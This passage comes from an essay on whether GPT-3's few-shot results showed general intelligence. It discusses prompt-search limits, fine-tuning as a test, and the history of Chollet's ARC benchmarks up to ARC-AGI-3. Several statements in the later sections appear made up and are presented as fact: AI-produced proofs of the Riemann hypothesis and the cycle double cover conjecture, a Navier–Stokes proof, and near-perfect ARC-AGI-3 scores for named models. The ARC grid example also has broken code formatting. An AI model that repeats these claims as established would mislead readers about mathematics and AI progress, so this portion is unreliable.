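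A claim that a model has a hidden ability therefore needs to specify a limit on the search. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. Any limit is partly arbitrary, and in the two-problem example the choice of limit changes which model looks better. The whole curve of success rate against number of attempts is more informative than one point on it, because it shows how much searching is needed to find the ability.

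A tester who reports that a model succeeded with a prompt should also report how many prompts failed first and whether the successful one works on new questions.

### The contribution of the person writing the prompt

Someone who keeps rewriting a prompt brings their own knowledge of language and the task to the test. Nost objected that the test then measures the human and the machine together, so nobody can tell which parts would be easy for the machine alone.

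The strength of this objection depends on how much information the prompt could carry. For a single yes-or-no question, a person who knows the answer can reword the question until the model gives it, so the result shows almost nothing. But "Let's think step by step" is about seven tokens long. Even if someone had picked it from all possible strings of that length, the choice would carry about 110 bits of information, which is enough to encode roughly a dozen two- or three-digit answers but can't explain why the model got hundreds more problems right.

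The sentence did contribute a useful idea, though, that the problems need to be worked through. A person had that idea, and the model didn't act on it unprompted. This objection is weaker for later models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning without being told to in the prompt, although people still choose the training problems and supply the answers.

Prompting effort can also distort comparisons between models. People excited about a large model may spend days on its prompts and try only one on a small model. Nost doubted that more effort would have improved the smallest GPT-2's results much, but pointed out that nobody knows without trying. Kojima and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using the same sentence on models of different sizes. Even so, the sentence that works best on a large model may not work best on a small one.

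### Fine-tuning as a stronger test

Nost proposed replacing prompts with tests that give the model a direct incentive to show what it can do. To test whether a mouse can learn a maze, an experimenter puts food at the end. The equivalent for a language model is to fine-tune it on the task or put it in a system that learns from rewards. Training then brings out the ability if it can, and the result no longer depends on whether someone thought of the right wording.

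Training may teach a model the ability it is supposed to reveal. A model that translates Kalamang after fine-tuning on thousands of sentence pairs may have known no Kalamang before. One precaution is to leave the model's parameters fixed and train only a small addition to it. Nost doubted that this was necessary, since adjusting only the bias terms, a small subset of the parameters, can achieve about as much as full fine-tuning. He thought such adjustments amplify or suppress patterns the model could already recognise. That is plausible for familiar tasks, but changing few parameters doesn't guarantee that the model learns nothing new.

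Another precaution is to limit the number of training examples. If a model can answer thousands of varied questions after training on 20 examples, it must have had most of the ability already. A control without pretraining also helps. The network that Yogatama and colleagues fine-tuned without pretraining did far worse than BERT, so fine-tuning alone hadn't produced BERT's score. The comparison can't show, however, how much of the ability BERT had before fine-tuning.

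Fine-tuning can also miss ability that a prompt brings out. Kojima and colleagues cite a score of 33% on GSM8K for a fine-tuned version of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Text-davinci-002 scored 40.7% with one sentence added to the prompt and no training on those problems. The two models differ, so the added sentence may not explain the whole gap, but a low score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that an ability is absent.

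## What general ability means and what later models show

Whether GPT-3's results were a sign of general ability depends partly on what "general" means. People in the debate used the word in at least three senses and rarely said which one they meant.

One meaning of general ability is breadth, or doing many different tasks adequately. Chalmers was struck by GPT-3's breadth. The few-shot results are direct evidence about breadth, because Brown and colleagues tested one model on dozens of benchmarks. Whether the examples taught GPT-3 a task or only identified it doesn't matter for breadth.

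General ability can also mean efficient learning, or picking up a new skill from little experience. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. He argued that skill alone is little evidence of intelligence, because a developer can get almost any level of skill at a particular task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If one program needs a hundred games to reach a certain strength at chess and another needs ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, other things being equal. GPT-3's few-shot scores could be relevant to efficient learning, but only where the model learned something from the examples, and whether it did is disputed.

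GPT-3's results are not evidence of lasting learning, because the model keeps nothing once the prompt is gone. A person who learns a filing system on Monday still knows it on Tuesday and can build on it. In her essay for Zimmermann and colleagues, Askell noted a related gap, which is that GPT-3 had no stable beliefs from one prompt to the next. It praised science when the prompt introduced it as Sarah, who likes science, and criticized science when the prompt introduced it as Bob, who thinks science is nonsense.

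The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that general intelligence was a useful goal. In an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he asked who cares whether the best self-driving system would also make a good babysitter, and suggested building the best possible system for each job. That may be good advice to engineers, but GPT-3 gained a broad range of abilities, including translation and answering trivia questions, as a by-product of learning to predict text.

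### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet designed a test of efficient learning to go with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle of this kind, with g for green, y for yellow and a dot for an empty cell:

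```
Example 1    g g g g .         g g g g .
             g . . g .    →    g y y g .
             g g g g .         g g g g .
```

Example 2    . g g g .         . g g g .
             . g . . .    →    . g . . .
             . g g g .         . g g g .

Test         g g g . g g g .
             g . g . g . . .   →    ?
             g . g . g g g .
             g g g . . . . .
```

The rule is to colour the inside of a closed outline yellow. In the test, the two cells inside the left-hand shape turn yellow and the open shape on the right stays the same. Solving the puzzle requires only ideas such as "object", "inside" and "closed", which Chollet assumed everyone has from early childhood.

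An ARC puzzle has the same form as a few-shot prompt with about three examples. Unlike the tasks in the GPT-3 paper, every puzzle has its own rule, and knowing French or trivia doesn't help. In 2020 Gwern suggested that something like ARC might capture the flexibility that he saw in GPT-3 and that standard benchmarks missed. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC itself, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which Chollet wrote for ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

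The score of zero somewhat exaggerates the failure, because an answer counts only if every cell is right. A model that got each cell right 95% of the time, independently, would complete a 10-by-10 grid without a mistake only 0.6% of the time. GPT-3 also had to read the grids as text. But programs that simply tried combinations of basic operations had solved up to half of the puzzles. GPT-3's failure still matters because this was the most relevant test available of whether it could learn new rules from a few examples.

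Four more years of larger and better-trained models barely helped. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, scored 5%.

### The jump in December 2024

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with more computing power. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating.

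According to the published token counts, o3 used about 55,000 tokens in each attempt at a puzzle, while GPT-3's context window held only 2,048. o3 made six attempts at each puzzle in the cheaper setting and 1,024 in the expensive one. The cheaper setting cost about $26 per puzzle, when ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one.

In his explanation, Chollet thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs, and of prompting as retrieving one and running it, which is close to task location. Such a model can be very skilled, but it can't handle a task for which it has no program. That requires combining pieces of what it knows into a new program. He suspected that o3 did this by searching through possible chains of reasoning, each a kind of program in plain English, until it found one that fitted the examples. He concluded that merely scaling up what developers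 had been doing from 2019 to 2023 "is not enough".

The scores support the conclusion better than they support the mechanism, which Chollet presented as speculation because OpenAI hadn't said how o3 worked. The comparison with GPT-3 is also complicated because OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The test puzzles had different rules, but they shared the format and many elements of the training puzzles.

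Such practice can achieve a lot even with a much smaller system. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on ARC puzzles, including the solved examples from the puzzles it would be tested on. The model has no knowledge of language and can do nothing except ARC puzzles, yet it scored 44%. Vakde points out that although every puzzle has a different rule, the training puzzles contain all the concepts needed for the evaluation puzzles. A good ARC score is therefore evidence that a system can recombine familiar concepts from a few examples, which a narrow system can also do to a fair extent.

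Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected it to score under 30% on the next version of the test. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025, keeps the format but uses harder puzzles, all of which people can solve without training. That December, ARC Prize (2025) reported a best score of 24% in its competition for low-cost systems and 37.6% for the best commercial model it had verified. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

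ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, drops the solved examples. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, in which a model plays a series of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The model sees the grid and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions it takes on each level with the number first-time human players take, and 100% means matching them on every level of every game. This scoring is close to Chollet's definition because it measures how much experience a player needs as well as whether it succeeds.

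Models did very poorly at first, with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scoring below 1%, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported. The table shows later scores, as percentages. The standard-set-up scores of the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The other scores come from ARC Prize's running table, *Results*, and its September post, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

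| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 92.5 | 7.8 | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 91.3 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100.0 |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The set-up in the last column also keeps the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the record when it gets long. GPT-5.6's 7.8% is therefore most comparable to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise in two months.

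GPT-5.6 could have done much better in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write down each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. With the same parameters, the model scored 95% on the public games, compared with 13% in the official set-up. When a game went badly, they ran it a second time with more reasoning and kept the better result. Some of the credit belongs to the people who supplied the method, which is roughly how a physicist works. GPT-6 Astra arrived at something similar without Zeng's procedure. ARC Prize found that it described unfamiliar games as sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them.

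Astra also took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it learns about as efficiently as people do within a game. GPT-3 never came close to that efficiency. However, Chollet's definition also takes into account the knowledge and experience a learner starts with, which the ARC-AGI-3 score does not. Astra starts with far more reading and practice than any person could fit into a lifetime.

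Some observers discount all of these results. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that laboratories now tune their systems to ARC's particular logic. The worry is reasonable for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which share a format that laboratories have had years to practise. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 36% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition, so practice alone can account for part of a score there too. Practice explains less of the results on ARC-AGI-3, where the format was new in March and each game has its own undisclosed rules and goal.

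ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before a model passed 85%. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about sixteen months at most, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones, a difference it calls the invention gap. By Chollet's 2024 criterion, it matters a lot whether ordinary people will find these tasks easy. If most people can't do them either, the test will measure something other than the distance between AI and general human ability.

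### Open problems in mathematics

A laboratory can train a model on puzzles like those in a test, but not on the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. OpenAI mentioned this proof when explaining why the low ARC-AGI-3 scores had puzzled it. The conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, is that any network that can't be split in two by cutting a single link has a set of loops that together run along every link exactly twice. In the autumn, OpenAI produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out.

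These proofs rule out Byrnes's view that models like GPT couldn't get more than a couple of steps away from common concepts. He may have been right about GPT-3, which had to answer at once. But a model that can write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning can take many short steps, check them and go back, and so end up far from anything in its training text.

The proofs are weaker evidence of general ability in the senses above. They show depth in one field, where a proof can be checked and a model can practise against the result. They also don't measure efficiency, since the models had read more mathematics than any mathematician. According to Faisal, the organisers of the ARC Prize concluded only that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and that it does so with the abilities ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as exploration, planning and memory.

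### How the early predictions turned out

Gwern was right in 2020 about the most important things. He expected larger models to keep improving and models pretrained on raw text to become "vital components" of later systems, which would use them for knowledge of the world. He was wrong to think that GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. Two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Gwern, 2022) listed several organisations that had already built their own GPT-3s.

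That review also made predictions for the following two years, and Gwern has since added his own verdicts. He had expected the large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He calls this "the most important wrong prediction", since the success of ChatGPT a few months later panicked them into doing so. He did better on reasoning, where he expected much more from what he called inner-monologue techniques, in which a model writes out its thoughts. He also named mathematics as a possible surprise, because he thought models good at coding, combined with written reasoning, search and more computing, might bring a sudden advance. The famous problems were solved later than his two-year window, but his list of ingredients was good.

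Gwern also predicted that lifelong learning would emerge naturally once developers trained models continuously. In a later note, he says that research still supports this but that it is "not used in practice yet". Lasting learning has advanced less than other abilities since GPT-3. The set-ups that did well on ARC-AGI-3 give a model a memory, but they store it as text outside the parameters and keep it for only one game.

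Nost made the clearest forecast on the other side. In a draft written in July 2021, he predicted that future language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language and get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but they would stay weak at it compared with their other abilities, and "little will come of it". He was right about the impact and routine work, but the ARC scores and the proofs show that he was badly wrong about reasoning. When he published the draft that November, he added that he no longer fully endorsed everything in it.

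He wrote about future language models without limiting his forecast to the effects of making them larger, so a reader who relied on him in 2021 would have expected the wrong thing. His forecast could be read more charitably as a claim only about growth in size, since the models that learned to reason also had other kinds of training. GPT-4o's 5% on ARC fits that reading.

Chalmers's forecast is harder to score. He thought human-level AGI was "still probably decades away", and only six years have passed. But Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* by four researchers, two of them philosophers, who conclude that "by reasonable standards" existing systems are already generally intelligent. That is hard to deny if the standard is breadth, but not if a general intelligence must also keep learning from what it does, as a person does in a new job.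 Either way, "decades" now looks too long, and his remark that the timelines were shortening looks right. He also suggested that other mechanisms might overcome the limits of language models, which is a more accurate description of what developers later did than a forecast of pure scaling would have been.

### Scale and the methods added later

The optimists of 2020 expected general AI sooner than most people did, and events since then have supported that expectation. This doesn't show that they interpreted the few-shot results correctly. They expected scale to be enough, but developers added a great deal besides scale: training to follow instructions, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, tools, and long written reasoning.

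The success of later models is almost no evidence about what GPT-3 was doing with its examples. Suppose someone in 2020 thought GPT-3 was equally likely to be learning new rules or only locating tasks it already knew, and would have given today's results a 60% chance if it was learning rules and a 50% chance if it was locating tasks, since developers could add other methods in either case. Seeing today's results would raise their probability that GPT-3 was learning new rules from 50% to about 55%. The experiments with changed labels and invented words are far better evidence on that question.

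nost's version of the enthusiasts' argument isolates the disputed step in the claim that more scale would bring more adaptation. He agreed that prediction error would keep falling as developers spent more on computing and data, that it might fall to the level of the true randomness in text, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities. But he doubted that models would become meaningfully smarter at a rate anyone could afford. Nobody has tested this cleanly, because no developer has scaled next-token prediction alone to the budgets of 2026. The closest thing to a test is the ARC record, where scores rose five percentage points in the four years from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, though GPT-4o had also had other kinds of training.

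Yet the added methods relied on abilities the pretrained model already had. In Chollet's account of o3, a pretrained language model guides the search, since there would otherwise be far too many chains of reasoning to try. Reinforcement learning often just makes a pretrained model's existing abilities more reliable, and step-by-step prompting did little for small models.

When two causes depend on each other like this, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Take these invented scores on a reasoning test:

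| | Pretraining only | With later training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0% | 5% |
| Large model | 5% | 75% |

Later training adds 70 points to the large pretrained model, which suggests that new methods explain nearly all the improvement, but increasing the size of the small trained model also adds 70 points, which suggests that scale does. Both calculations are correct, and the conclusion depends on the starting model. Chollet compared o3 with GPT-4o, which is the first kind of comparison, so it was bound to favour new methods.

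The small ARC systems, which work without a large pretrained model, solve a respectable share of one kind of puzzle and nothing else. The optimists' claim is strongest on breadth, which came from pretraining on text. Optimists can also point to ARC-AGI-3. A model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game while its parameters stay fixed is doing in-context learning as the GPT-3 paper defined it, and the rules are new enough that this is very hard to describe as picking out a task the model learned in training. But GPT-3 learned from a list of solved examples that a person had written, while GPT-6 Astra learns from the results of its own experiments and pages of its own reasoning about them.

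Of the people writing in 2020, orthonormal came closest to predicting what happened when they suggested that refinements and more computing power might be enough without another conceptual breakthrough. Whether reinforcement learning on chains of thought counts as a refinement or a breakthrough is partly a matter of taste. Chollet would call it a breakthrough, but its parts were familiar in 2020, when Gwern was already describing game-playing systems that had learned from rewards and search.

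Sceptics can fairly say that few-shot prompting was not the route to later progress in abstract reasoning. Nostalgebraist had forecast that little would come of such reasoning in language models, but he had also said that AGI would need a better way to use what a model knew. The progress came from reinforcement learning, whose rewards are much like the food he later wanted to put at the end of the maze.
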